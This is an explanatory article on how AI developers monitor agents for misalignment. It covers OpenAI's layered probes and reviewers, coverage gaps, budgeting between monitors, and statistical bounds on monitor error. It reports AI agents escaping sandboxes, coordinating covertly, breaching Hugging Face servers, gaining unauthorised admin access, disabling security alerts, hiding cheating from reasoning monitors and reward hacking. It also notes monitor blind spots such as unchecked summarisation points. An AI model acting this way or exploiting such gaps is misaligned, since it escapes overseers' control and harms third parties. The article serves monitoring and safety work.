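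OpenAI's monitoring system has four automated layers, and the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases. This table is based on accounts from NDTV Profit and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

| Layer | What it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The agent's internal activations | Everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Cases that look suspicious |
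| 2. Investigating agent | The agent's full history, the purpose of the task, and the results of code the investigator runs itself | Sensitive workloads go to layer 3, other security alerts go straight to people |
| 3. Automated investigation | The same records, plus network logs, other system data and past incidents | Alerts to human responders |

The layer 1 reviewer has the same context that the agent had when it acted. An agent's context can hold only a limited amount of text, so during long tasks the agent periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. Misbehaviour spread over several stretches of work between summaries could look harmless in each one. The investigating agent can read all the stretches, but only in cases the reviewer has flagged.

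Layer 2 has two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for incidents that may need a quick response, such as an agent escaping from its sandbox (the isolated environment it is meant to stay in). Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. OpenAI can tolerate more false alarms from the alignment investigators, because reading one takes up some of a researcher's time, while a false alarm from a security investigator can disturb someone at night.

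### Where OpenAI skips the probes

OpenAI tunes the probes for high recall, but traffic from two sources skips them and goes straight to the reviewer. One is reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results) on OpenAI's most capable models. The other is employees' use of Codex.

NDTV Profit gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes", which is ambiguous. Sensitivity is another word for recall, so OpenAI may think the probes miss too much in this traffic. It could also mean they flag too much of it to be useful. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, which fits the first reading better. A probe learns from labelled examples, and a model in training may misbehave in ways that nobody has examples of yet. Anthropic and Google use their probes to look for requests about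 weapons and cyberattacks, which are much easier to describe in advance.

Whatever the exact reason, OpenAI does not rely on its cheapest monitor, the probes, for some of its most sensitive work. Skipping the probes is expensive because the reviewer then has to read all of this traffic, which is ten times as much if the probes would otherwise forward a tenth of it.

The choice of reviewer model therefore has a large effect on cost. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. However, OpenAI acknowledges that part of the difference arose because it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. It did not publish the detection rates, so outsiders can't judge whether a different model with its own prompt would be good enough.

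### Checking 5% of what the probes let through

For the traffic that does go through the probes, the random sample gives OpenAI a way to estimate how much they miss. Suppose the later layers find three confirmed cases of misbehaviour in a month's sample. The sample contains one in 20 of the unflagged cases, so the estimate for all unflagged traffic is

missed cases = 3 / 0.05 = 60

The estimate includes the three cases that the sample caught. It is very uncertain because it rests on only those three, and its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 175. Finding no cases in the sample would not be conclusive either. If the probes had missed 60 cases, a 5% sample would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of containing none of them.

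OpenAI could combine this with the cases that the probes flagged. If the later layers confirmed 240 of those, the probes' estimated recall would be

240 / (240 + 60) = 80%

With 12 missed cases instead of 60, the figure would be 95%, and with 175 it would be 58%. A month of data like this would be too little to tell a very good first stage from a poor one. A longer period would help, provided the probes and traffic stayed much the same.

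The calculation also counts only the misbehaviour that the reviewer recognises. If the reviewer overlooks a quarter of the cases it receives, the three confirmed cases imply 3 / (0.05 × 0.75) = 80 misses, 20 more than the formula gives. The recall estimate stays at 80% if the reviewer also overlooks a quarter of the flagged cases, because both counts shrink by the same proportion. But the estimate will be too high if the cases the probes miss are also harder for the reviewer to recognise. This is a real concern because Karne's monitors often missed the same mildly worded requests. One way to test for it is to send some of the sample directly to the investigating agent or a person, even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

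If the probes flag 5% of traffic, sampling 5% of the rest adds another 4.75% of traffic to review, which nearly doubles the reviewer's workload. A smaller sample would take less work to review but would find far fewer misses. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews part of its internal traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%. The incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests fell in that part. A 0.2% sample would miss all of 60 harmful cases about 89% of the time.

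Some failures are so rare that even a large sample won't contain them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures may require prolonged observation and that monitors may miss misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore also uses "auditor" agents, which keep changing a task or its environment to provoke a model into misbehaving and test whether the company's safeguards detect it. This produces many more failures for the monitors to catch than ordinary traffic would, though they may differ from the failures in normal work.

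### Traffic that no monitor reads

The July 2026 incident began in an internal cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors, so neither the random sample nor the auditors would have caught it.

According to Diario TI, agents based on an internal research model, IM1, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They coordinated through an improvised message board in a tool for storing software packages. They then ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials for its platform. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

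A monitor's recall describes only the cases it reads. For a whole organisation, the relevant figure is

effective recall = coverage × recall

where coverage is the share of all misbehaviour that occurs in monitored traffic. With 80% coverage and 95% recall, a monitor catches 76% of all misbehaviour. Replacing it with a perfect monitor would raise this only to 80%, while extending the original monitor to 95% coverage would raise it to 90%. In the evaluation where the July incident began, coverage was zero, so the quality of the monitors made no difference.

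The share of traffic a company monitors can be a poor guide to coverage in this sense. If a company monitors 90% of its traffic but half of the misbehaviour happens in the other 10%, coverage is only 50%. A cybersecurity evaluation may be a small part of traffic, but it gives agents a reason to attack computers and the tools to do it.

Developers can also miss traffic they believe they are monitoring. METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks from 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitors did not check the points where an agent summarised its earlier work. If misbehaviour was spread evenly across the traffic, monitors that caught 90% of it in the traffic they reviewed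 would have caught only 81% overall. But agents summarise mainly in long sessions, where they have more time to go wrong, so the loss could have been larger.

METR and Redwood also found ways for an agent to delay or avoid review. They tested only the version in use until 21 July, before the expansion. They describe the exercise as a pilot in which OpenAI could redact confidential information. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

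The expanded system now reviews frontier training and internal Codex use at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its work. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. For models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model can use tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says monitoring covers all internal deployments that use tools.

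Coverage is narrower outside the company. A version of the system monitors customers' use of tools with models that exceed OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk, but it covers only some types of API request. Agreements not to retain customers' data can also limit the context available to the monitors. This version can pause a conversation or alert a business customer's security team, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers.

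### A replay and a live detection

OpenAI tested the expanded system on the recorded activity from the July incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI believes this would have given people enough time to intervene.

The replay result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about future incidents. OpenAI strengthened the monitors in response to the incident, so the replay tested them on a case their designers already knew. No outside group has published a check of the result. The replay also covers only one incident and doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings would raise in an ordinary week.

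OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from alerting staff around the clock for every workload. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can reach a responder at any hour. Alerts from other traffic go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. The July incident started in an evaluation, so under these rules an alert on a Friday evening could wait about 60 hours, until Monday morning. A lead of 30 hours would be too short unless the system paused the agents automatically. It can already do this for some critical alerts, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

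An agent can also interfere with the alerts. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

The September 2026 detection is better evidence because it happened live. During a training run, a model in a supposedly isolated environment reached the internet. Business Today reports that the model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen its containment.

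This shows that the monitors and the people behind them can respond quickly to a real escape. But it is one success, and nobody knows how many similar cases the monitors missed. It also happened in training, where alerts reach people at any hour, so the response might have been slower elsewhere. The pause suggests that this was one of the frontier runs that skip the probes, which are the cheapest layer. If so, the detection doesn't show how well the probes work.

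### Reading the agent's reasoning

The reviewer in layer 1 depends on evidence that the agent produces. An agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, can reveal its intentions long before its actions do. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study, found that a frontier model's reasoning commonly spelled out how it meant to get around a task. In the paper's example, a model given a hard programming problem writes that it will try to skip some of the tests. The study leaves open whether such reasoning reflects everything that influences the model.

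OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how easily misbehaviour can be detected from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability can fall even if the monitor stays the same. If training lowers a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without revealing it, as OpenAI has observed in experiments. OpenAI therefore keeps training examples that a misalignment monitor flags and leaves their rewards unchanged. The disadvantage is that a model can still be rewarded for misbehaviour that OpenAI has detected.

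Developers have found it difficult to keep a model's reasoning from affecting its rewards. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that during some training of recent OpenAI models, the language models that helped set the rewards could read the chain of thought. Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that its own mistake had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

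According to Diario TI, OpenAI believes that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. That could reduce the reviewer's recall even without such mistakes. It could also make the random sample look better than it should, because the reviewer would find fewer of the cases in it.

The network logs in layer 3 don't depend on what an agent writes, so they could expose an agent that hides its intentions. But the investigators compare the logs with an agent's records only after the reviewer has flagged a case. If an agent's reasoning looks innocent, the investigators will check the logs only if the reviewer finds its use of tools suspicious.

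## Dividing a fixed budget between cheap and expensive checks

A thorough reviewer such as OpenAI's investigating agent costs too much to run on everything, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose what it reads. A 2026 study tested a very cheap way to make that choice, using messages from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Moltbook has more than two million registered agents and no human users, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). In the study, small embedding models screened the agents' messages so that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to review only the suspicious ones. The researchers had 9,971 labelled messages.

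### Screening by resemblance

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. MiniLM is one of the smallest embedding models in common use. A popular version has about 22 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as GLiGuard, and produces a vector of 384 numbers for each text.

To screen a message, the filter compares its vector x with the vector e of each labelled example:

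similarity = (x · e) / (|x| |e|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a similarity near 0 means the texts have little in common.

There are several ways to turn similarities into a score. One is to take the five most similar examples and let each vote in proportion to its similarity. Suppose their similarities are 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.65, and the first, second and fourth are harmful. The score is then

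(0.82 + 0.79 + 0.70) / (0.82 + 0.79 + 0.74 + 0.70 + 0.65) = 0.62

The filter computes each example's vector once and stores it. Comparing a new message with 10,000 stored vectors takes about 7.7 million operations, fewer than MiniLM uses to process a single token. An operator can extend the filter to a new kind of harm by adding examples, without retraining.

Long messages are a problem here, as they were for Google's averaging probes. A single vector represents the whole message, so a harmful sentence in a long post barely changes it. The popular version of MiniLM also cuts off everything after the first 256 tokens by default. Splitting long messages into pieces and scoring each one separately solves both problems. However, using the highest score for the whole message gives long messages more chances to raise a false alarm, as happened with Google's MultiMax probe.

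### What the filters saved and lost

The filters would save a projected half to nearly two-thirds of the cost of having GPT-5.5 review everything. Filters this small cost almost nothing, so GPT-5.5 still accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost. The filters cut second-stage costs by a factor of two to three, compared with about 18 for Anthropic's probe.

Savings of this size are worthwhile only if the filter's recall is high. A developer could save half the cost by having GPT-5.5 read a random half of the messages, which would catch half of the harm that GPT-5.5 can recognise. Reading a random third would save two-thirds of the cost and catch a third of that harm. Only the recall above those levels is due to the filter. The share of the cost saved can also differ from the share of messages the filter removes. If long messages are more likely to be flagged, sending 40% of messages to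 GPT-5.5 will cost more than 40% of the full price.

The filters missed the study's recall target on social engineering, where an attacker manipulates someone into revealing a secret or doing something harmful. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a separate study of the platform, calls social engineering the most consequential type of attack there. A good average recall would therefore give the platform's operator little reassurance.

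Embedding filters rely on an assumption that may not hold for this kind of attack. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) hypothesises that malicious intent occupies a connected region among the vectors, which would let a filter recognise attacks it has no examples of. In support, it cites earlier work in which simple classifiers that use embeddings beat fine-tuned language models at a 1% false-alarm rate. But a message asking another agent to share its password "to verify the account" may look much like genuine technical support, because the two share a topic and tone and differ mainly in what the sender wants. Karne's monitors had similar trouble when mild wording hid the aim of a request.

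A filter with English examples will catch an attack in Indonesian only if the embedding model places similar messages in the two languages close together. An alternative is to translate every message into English first. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* cites evidence that this works better for detecting toxic text, especially in less common languages. However, translation can change the meaning of a jailbreak, and it adds a cost to every message.

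### A budget for monitoring and for acting

The Moltbook savings count only the cost of review. A developer also has to pay for whatever happens after a flag, such as a person checking an agent's code. *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, puts both costs into one problem:

maximise the share of harmful cases in which the developer intervenes

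subject to: average cost of monitors + average cost of interventions ≤ budget

The budget limits the average cost per exchange, so the developer can spend a lot on one exchange and almost nothing on the next. Harmless exchanges account for nearly all of the cost, so the aim is to catch as much harm as possible for a given amount spent on checking them.

A more accurate monitor can lower recall when the budget is fixed. If running it uses up most of the money, the developer can better tell which cases to act on but can no longer afford to act on many of them.

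### Which cases to act on

The order in which to intervene comes from the likelihood ratio. For a monitor's score s, it is

likelihood ratio = P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)

The ratio for a score is the share of harmful cases that get that score divided by the share of harmless cases that do. If 50% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones score "high", the ratio for a high score is 50.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any given false-alarm rate, no rule has higher recall than one that flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios first. Suppose one group of cases has a ratio of 50 and another has a ratio of 4, and a developer flags some of the second group but not all of the first. Moving 0.1 percentage points of false alarms from the second group to the first loses 0.4 points of recall and gains 5. Such swaps keep raising recall until the developer flags every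 case in the first group.

The probability that a case is harmful depends on both its likelihood ratio and the prevalence of harmful cases. But a change in prevalence changes the odds of harm by the same factor for every score, so the cases stay in the same order. A developer who doesn't know the prevalence can still work out which cases to check first.

The ratio also gives different monitors a common scale. A score of 0.9 from one monitor might have a ratio of 3, while a 0.6 from another has a ratio of 60. Averaging the raw scores would give the first monitor too much influence. If the monitors' errors are unrelated within the harmful cases and within the harmless ones, the developer can multiply the two ratios. Otherwise, the developer has to compare how often each pair of scores occurs in harmful cases and in harmless ones.

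### When to pay for a second opinion

A second monitor can improve a decision only if one of its possible answers would change that decision. Suppose the budget lets a developer intervene whenever the ratio is above 5, and a flag from the second monitor multiplies the ratio by 16, while no flag divides it by about 5. A case with a ratio of 0.1 after the first monitor can rise only to 1.6, so the developer would let it pass either way. A case with a ratio of 50 can fall only to about 10, so the developer would intervene either way. Money spent on the second monitor is wasted in both cases. A case with a ratio of 4 could rise to 64 or fall to about 0.8, so the second monitor's answer determines whether the developer intervenes.

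The following example uses invented figures for 10,000 exchanges. The first monitor costs $0.001 per exchange and sorts exchanges into three bands. The second monitor costs $0.03 per exchange and flags 80% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones in every band. A person can then check an exchange for $2 and always recognises harm. The total budget is $340.

| First monitor's score | Share of harmful | Share of harmless | Ratio | Ratio if second monitor flags | Ratio if it does not |
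|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 89% | 0.11 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 40% | 10% | 4 | 64 | 0.84 |
| High | 50% | 1% | 50 | 800 | 10.5 |

Running both monitors on every exchange costs $10 + $300 = $310, and the remaining $30 pays for 15 human checks. The developer should first check the exchanges with both a high score and a flag from the second monitor. This group contains 50% × 80% = 40% of all harmful exchanges and about five harmless ones. The other ten checks cover a fifth of the flagged exchanges in the middle band, which adds 6.4 points and brings recall to 46%.

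If the second monitor reads only the middle band, it costs $30 instead of $300, and $300 remains for 150 checks. One hundred cover the whole high band, which holds 50% of the harmful exchanges. The other 50 cover every flagged exchange in the middle band, which adds 40% × 80% = 32 points. Recall rises to 82% with the same monitors and total cost.

| Plan | Cost of monitors | Human checks | Recall |
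|---|---|---|---|
| Check at random | $0 | 170 | 1.7% |
| First monitor only | $10 | 165 | 53% |
| Both monitors on everything | $310 | 15 | 46% |
| Second monitor in the middle band only | $40 | 150 | 82% |

These figures exclude the cost of checking the harmful exchanges, which is tiny when they are rare. Running both monitors on every exchange does worse than using only the first. If 100 of a million exchanges were harmful, the best of these plans would find 82 of them for $34,000, or about $415 each.

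The low band contains the remaining 10% of harmful exchanges, but finding them is expensive. Running the second monitor on this band would cost another $267 and raise 445 false alarms, which would cost $890 to check. The total is $1,157 for eight more points of recall, or about $145 a point. In the middle band, the second monitor and the checks together cost $130 for 32 points, or about $4 a point.

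Where to use the second monitor also depends on the budget. With $150 instead of $340, the developer can no longer check the whole high band, so the second monitor's answer starts to matter there. Recall is about 35% if the second monitor still reads only the middle band, and about 71% if it reads both the middle and high bands. A cascade that sends only middling scores to its second stage, as Google's does with its probes and Gemini, therefore suits a developer who can afford to act on every high score.

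### How far the gain depends on the assumptions

*Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors* automates this kind of comparison. Given each monitor's cost and performance, its algorithm tries every plan for which monitors to run and when, and assigns interventions by likelihood ratio. In a code-review setting, the algorithm more than doubled recall compared with a naive baseline. The paper also shows that two monitors together can outperform either one alone on the same budget.

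A doubling of recall is plausible, but it depends as much on the baseline as on the method. In the invented example, choosing where to run the second monitor raised recall by a factor of 1.8 over running both on everything, but only by a factor of 1.6 over the first monitor alone. With a budget of $2,000, a developer could run both monitors on everything and still pay for 845 human checks, and the difference in recall would almost disappear.

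The example also assumes that the second monitor is as accurate in the middle band as elsewhere, which is optimistic because those exchanges were hard for the first monitor to classify. If the second monitor flags only 50% of the harmful exchanges there and 15% of the harmless ones, the developer can check only a third of the flagged exchanges in that band. Recall then falls from 82% to 57%, compared with 53% for the first monitor alone.

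To guard against attackers who aim for a low score, a developer could send a random 5% of the low band to the second monitor, much as OpenAI samples what its probes let through. In the example, this would cost about $58 including the human checks, or a sixth of the budget, and raise recall by only 0.4 points. That gain alone would not justify the spending, but the sample can reveal whether the low band contains more harm than the developer thought.

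Maximising total recall can also mean catching less of one kind of harm in order to catch more of another. If social engineering is hard to tell from ordinary conversation, its likelihood ratios are low, and the algorithm will allocate the budget to attacks that are easier to find. A developer who considers social engineering three times as harmful can count each case three times, which triples its contribution to the ratio. Alternatively, the developer can require a minimum recall for each kind of harm and accept a lower total. For a filter like those on Moltbook, that could mean a lower threshold for messages that resemble known social engineering, which would require more GPT-5.5 reviews.

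### When most cases are bad

All of this assumes that harm is rare, but it isn't always. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying the inside of AI models, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that three open models engaged in reward hacking in 50% to 96% of their attempts on three benchmarks for agents. The models were Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Goodfire's examples include copying a memorised solution and reasoning about hidden tests, so its definition is fairly broad.

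Goodfire built activation probes to detect reward hacking. It found a starting direction in the model's activations by subtracting one average from another, as Karne did for the harm reading, using simple pieces of synthetic code as examples. Goodfire says that its probes catch reward hacking that language models miss when they read the target's chain of thought, and that the probes work well beyond their training data. It calls the alternative, having a second language model judge the outputs, slow and "prohibitively expensive". Goodfire has monitoring technology to promote, so its claims need independent checking.

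Whether a language-model judge is affordable depends mainly on the length of the transcripts it reads. Goodfire cites an investigation in which Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts. If each were 2,000 tokens long and the judge cost $1 per million tokens, reading them all would cost about $960,000, which a large developer could afford for one investigation. At 100,000 tokens each, it would cost about $48 million, or $2.4 million if a free first stage sent only 5% of the transcripts to the judge.

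A cascade can save much less on the benchmarks Goodfire tested. Even a perfect first monitor has to send every bad case to the second stage, so it can save at most half of the second stage's cost when 50% of cases are bad, and at most 4% when 96% are bad. A probe can save a lot of money on these benchmarks only if its verdict is final.

A final verdict is easier to trust when bad cases are common. A probe with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would have 96% precision if three-quarters of attempts were reward hacking.

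The budget may be better spent on finding the causes of reward hacking than on catching every hack. Goodfire suggests using flags to find broken training environments and impossible tasks, which encourage models to cheat, and fixing them before training continues. One repair can prevent thousands of hacks. If half of the attempts in an environment involve reward hacking, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of containing at least one, so a developer could use an expensive judge to read only those five. The developer would still need probes to pause a run while the hacking is under way, since that requires monitoring every attempt.

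## How a monitor's error rate can be bounded

To divide a budget well, a developer must estimate how often each monitor is wrong from a limited number of labelled cases. A low error rate on a small test may be luck. An upper bound is the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the test result, and it is often much higher than the published figure.

### What nine misses in 52 can show

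In Anthropic's test on 52 real overeager actions, Claude Code's classifier missed 17%, which corresponds to nine actions. If the 52 are independent draws from all such actions, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, starts at the miss rate that would give nine or more misses only 2.5% of the time, which is about 8%. It ends at the rate that would give nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time, which is about 30%. (The section on Claude Code gave 9% for the lower end, which comes from an approximate formula.)

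The simplest textbook formula takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it gives 7% to 28%, which is a little too low at both ends. If the monitor misses nothing in the test, the formula gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the monitor will never miss anything. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites research that found these intervals unreliable for tests with a few hundred cases or fewer.

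The fast filter's 6.6% miss rate is probably an average over several runs, since it falls between three misses in 52 (5.8%) and four in 52 (7.7%). Averaging reduces the randomness in the filter's answers, but the sample is still only 52 actions. The exact confidence interval is about 1% to 16% for three misses and 2% to 19% for four, so the filter could miss almost a fifth of such actions.

The classifier's false-alarm rate is known much more precisely than its miss rate. It was 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5% if those actions are independent. Developers usually know less about misses because real harmful cases are scarce, while harmless ones are easy to collect.

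### How long a clean run has to be

A monitor with a miss rate of m catches n independent harmful cases in a row with probability

(1 − m)^n

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, a developer needs enough cases to bring this probability down to 5%. That takes about 3/m cases, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The last column of the table shows how much ordinary traffic would contain that many harmful cases at the 0.01% prevalence from the first section.

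| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful cases needed, with no miss | Ordinary traffic containing that many |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 590,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million |

Few developers can label three million exchanges to find 299 harmful ones, so developers mostly write the harmful cases themselves or collect them from attack tests. The bound then applies only to cases of that kind.

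A good monitor can easily fail such a test. The 299-case test, which allows no misses, is meant to rule out a miss rate of 1%, but a monitor with a true miss rate of half that would pass only 22% of the time. A test that allows one miss needs 473 cases to support the same conclusion. The developer must choose between the tests before running either, because adding cases after each failure gives a poor monitor extra chances to pass.

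Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests of whether a model gives harmful answers. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, 59% of the time. Passing them all lowers the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 23%. Lowering those odds tenfold would take 4,602 prompts, but 458 are enough to do the same for rates of 1% and 0.5%. Kaur therefore argues that ordinary benchmarks are useful for common failures but nearly useless for very rare ones.

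### Why 720 attempts may count as only 72

Anthropic commissioned 720 prompt-injection attempts, consisting of 72 scenarios run ten times each, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts on one model were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 0.42%, but repeated runs of the same scenario may not be independent, and with only 72 independent attempts the limit would be 4.1%.

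The right limit depends on which attacks the developer is asking about. For the same 72 scenarios, 0.42% is a fair limit on the average success rate, because each run is a new attempt at a known attack. For new scenarios of the same kind, each scenario should count as one trial, which the defence fails if any of the ten attempts succeeds. Up to 4.1% of such scenarios could then have at least one success in ten. This is the safer figure, because real attackers will bring new scenarios.

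Statisticians estimate how much information repeated attempts add from the correlation ρ between attempts at the same scenario. With m attempts at each,

effective number of trials = total attempts / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation within a scenario | Effective number of trials | Upper limit on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 79 | 3.7% |
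| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Kaur warns that putting an effective number into a binomial formula gives only a rough limit.

Repeated judgments by the same model can be very highly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would have contained less than two. Attacks on an agent may vary more from run to run than these judgments did, and Anthropic doesn't report the correlation. Still, a developer who runs a small monitor ten times on each test case should not count the results as ten cases.

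If some attempts succeed, the developer can average the results within each scenario and calculate the margin of error from those averages. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites this rule for repeated answers to one question. It also cites a minimum of about 50 groups, because margins calculated from fewer groups tend to be too small.

Kaur gives a published example of a developer not making the unit clear. In the documentation for Claude 2, an older model, Anthropic reports harmful responses for four of 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users, is unknown.

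Repeated checks also raise the false-alarm rate for a whole task. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if a monitor flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will flag 40% of harmless tasks with ten steps and 64% of those with twenty. A developer who has to review or stop a whole task after one flag therefore needs a bound on the false-alarm rate per task.

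### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

These intervals apply to a monitor whose threshold the developer has already fixed. In conformal risk control, the developer instead picks an acceptable error rate and uses labelled cases, called calibration data, to find a threshold that meets it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a simple monitor called CRC Monitor.

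While the target model writes, a separate model gives the text so far a safety score at every step. CRC Monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below the threshold. Low scores are suspicious here, unlike in earlier sections. The monitor misses an unsafe output if the output's lowest score is at or above the threshold, so calibration needs only the lowest score from each case.

Suppose the developer has n unsafe calibration cases and wants a miss rate of at most ε. A higher threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The rule is to choose the lowest threshold at which the number of missed calibration cases, k, satisfies

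(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen case as if the monitor had missed it. With 99 unsafe cases and a target of 5%, the condition is (k + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.05, so the monitor may miss at most four of them. Each unsafe case has a lowest score. If the five highest of these 99 scores are 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.72, the developer sets the threshold just above 0.72. The monitor then misses the four cases with higher scores and catches the other 95.

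This works because, if the next unsafe case and the 99 come from the same source in random order, the new case is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The monitor can miss it only if the case's lowest score is among the five highest, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. This holds for any distribution of scores and any quality of model, provided the cases are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information.

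### Average and high-confidence guarantees

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. An unlucky set can lead to a threshold with a higher miss rate, and the developer won't know it. With 99 cases and four allowed misses, the true miss rate exceeds 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and exceeds 9% for about 5% of them.

Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which keeps the true rate below the target for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. With a 5% target, an exact binomial calculation then allows a threshold based on 99 cases to miss at most one of them, instead of four. Their own formula is somewhat more cautious. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies this type of guarantee to language-model outputs. The average guarantee requires at least 19 cases for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.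 The stricter guarantee, at 95% confidence, requires the 59 and 299 given by the rule of three. A developer deploying one monitor has only one calibration set, so the stricter version is better if a miss could be catastrophic.

With too little data, the procedure cannot set a useful threshold. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for one agent benchmark and wanted 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay below 5% or 10%, which requires at least 59 or 29 cases respectively. The procedure therefore set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

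How much a bound guarantees also depends on its denominator. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone's screen, and limits the share of all actions that are harmful and go ahead, with 1% as an example limit. If only 0.01% of the actions an agent attempts are harmful, a monitor that blocks nothing already meets that limit. A bound on the miss rate would rule out this monitor, because it misses every harmful action.

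### How CRC Monitor compares with a more complex method

In their main experiments, Schirmer and colleagues set a limit on false alarms and measured how many bad outputs the monitor caught. They compared the monitor with e-valuator, which uses the whole history of scores. For each step, e-valuator trains a classifier to estimate how much more likely that history is for a bad output than for a good one, and it raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough.

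Two tests used step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Mistral-7B solved 26% of the problems and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90%. The other tests used FineHarm, a set of exchanges labelled for harm, and conversations in which people hired by Anthropic had tried to provoke harmful answers. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives approximate results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. Each pair of results lists CRC Monitor first and e-valuator second.

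| Test | Bad outputs caught | Average point of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% / 80% | 35% / 40% of the way through |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% / 76% | 40% / 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% / 99.5% | 14% / 14% |
| Anthropic conversations | 32% / 54% | 26% / 55% |

CRC Monitor matches the more complex method on three of the four tests and is often faster. Its speed advantage on Anthropic's conversations is hard to interpret because the average covers only the outputs each monitor caught. E-valuator caught many more, and the extra ones may have become recognisable only late in the conversation.

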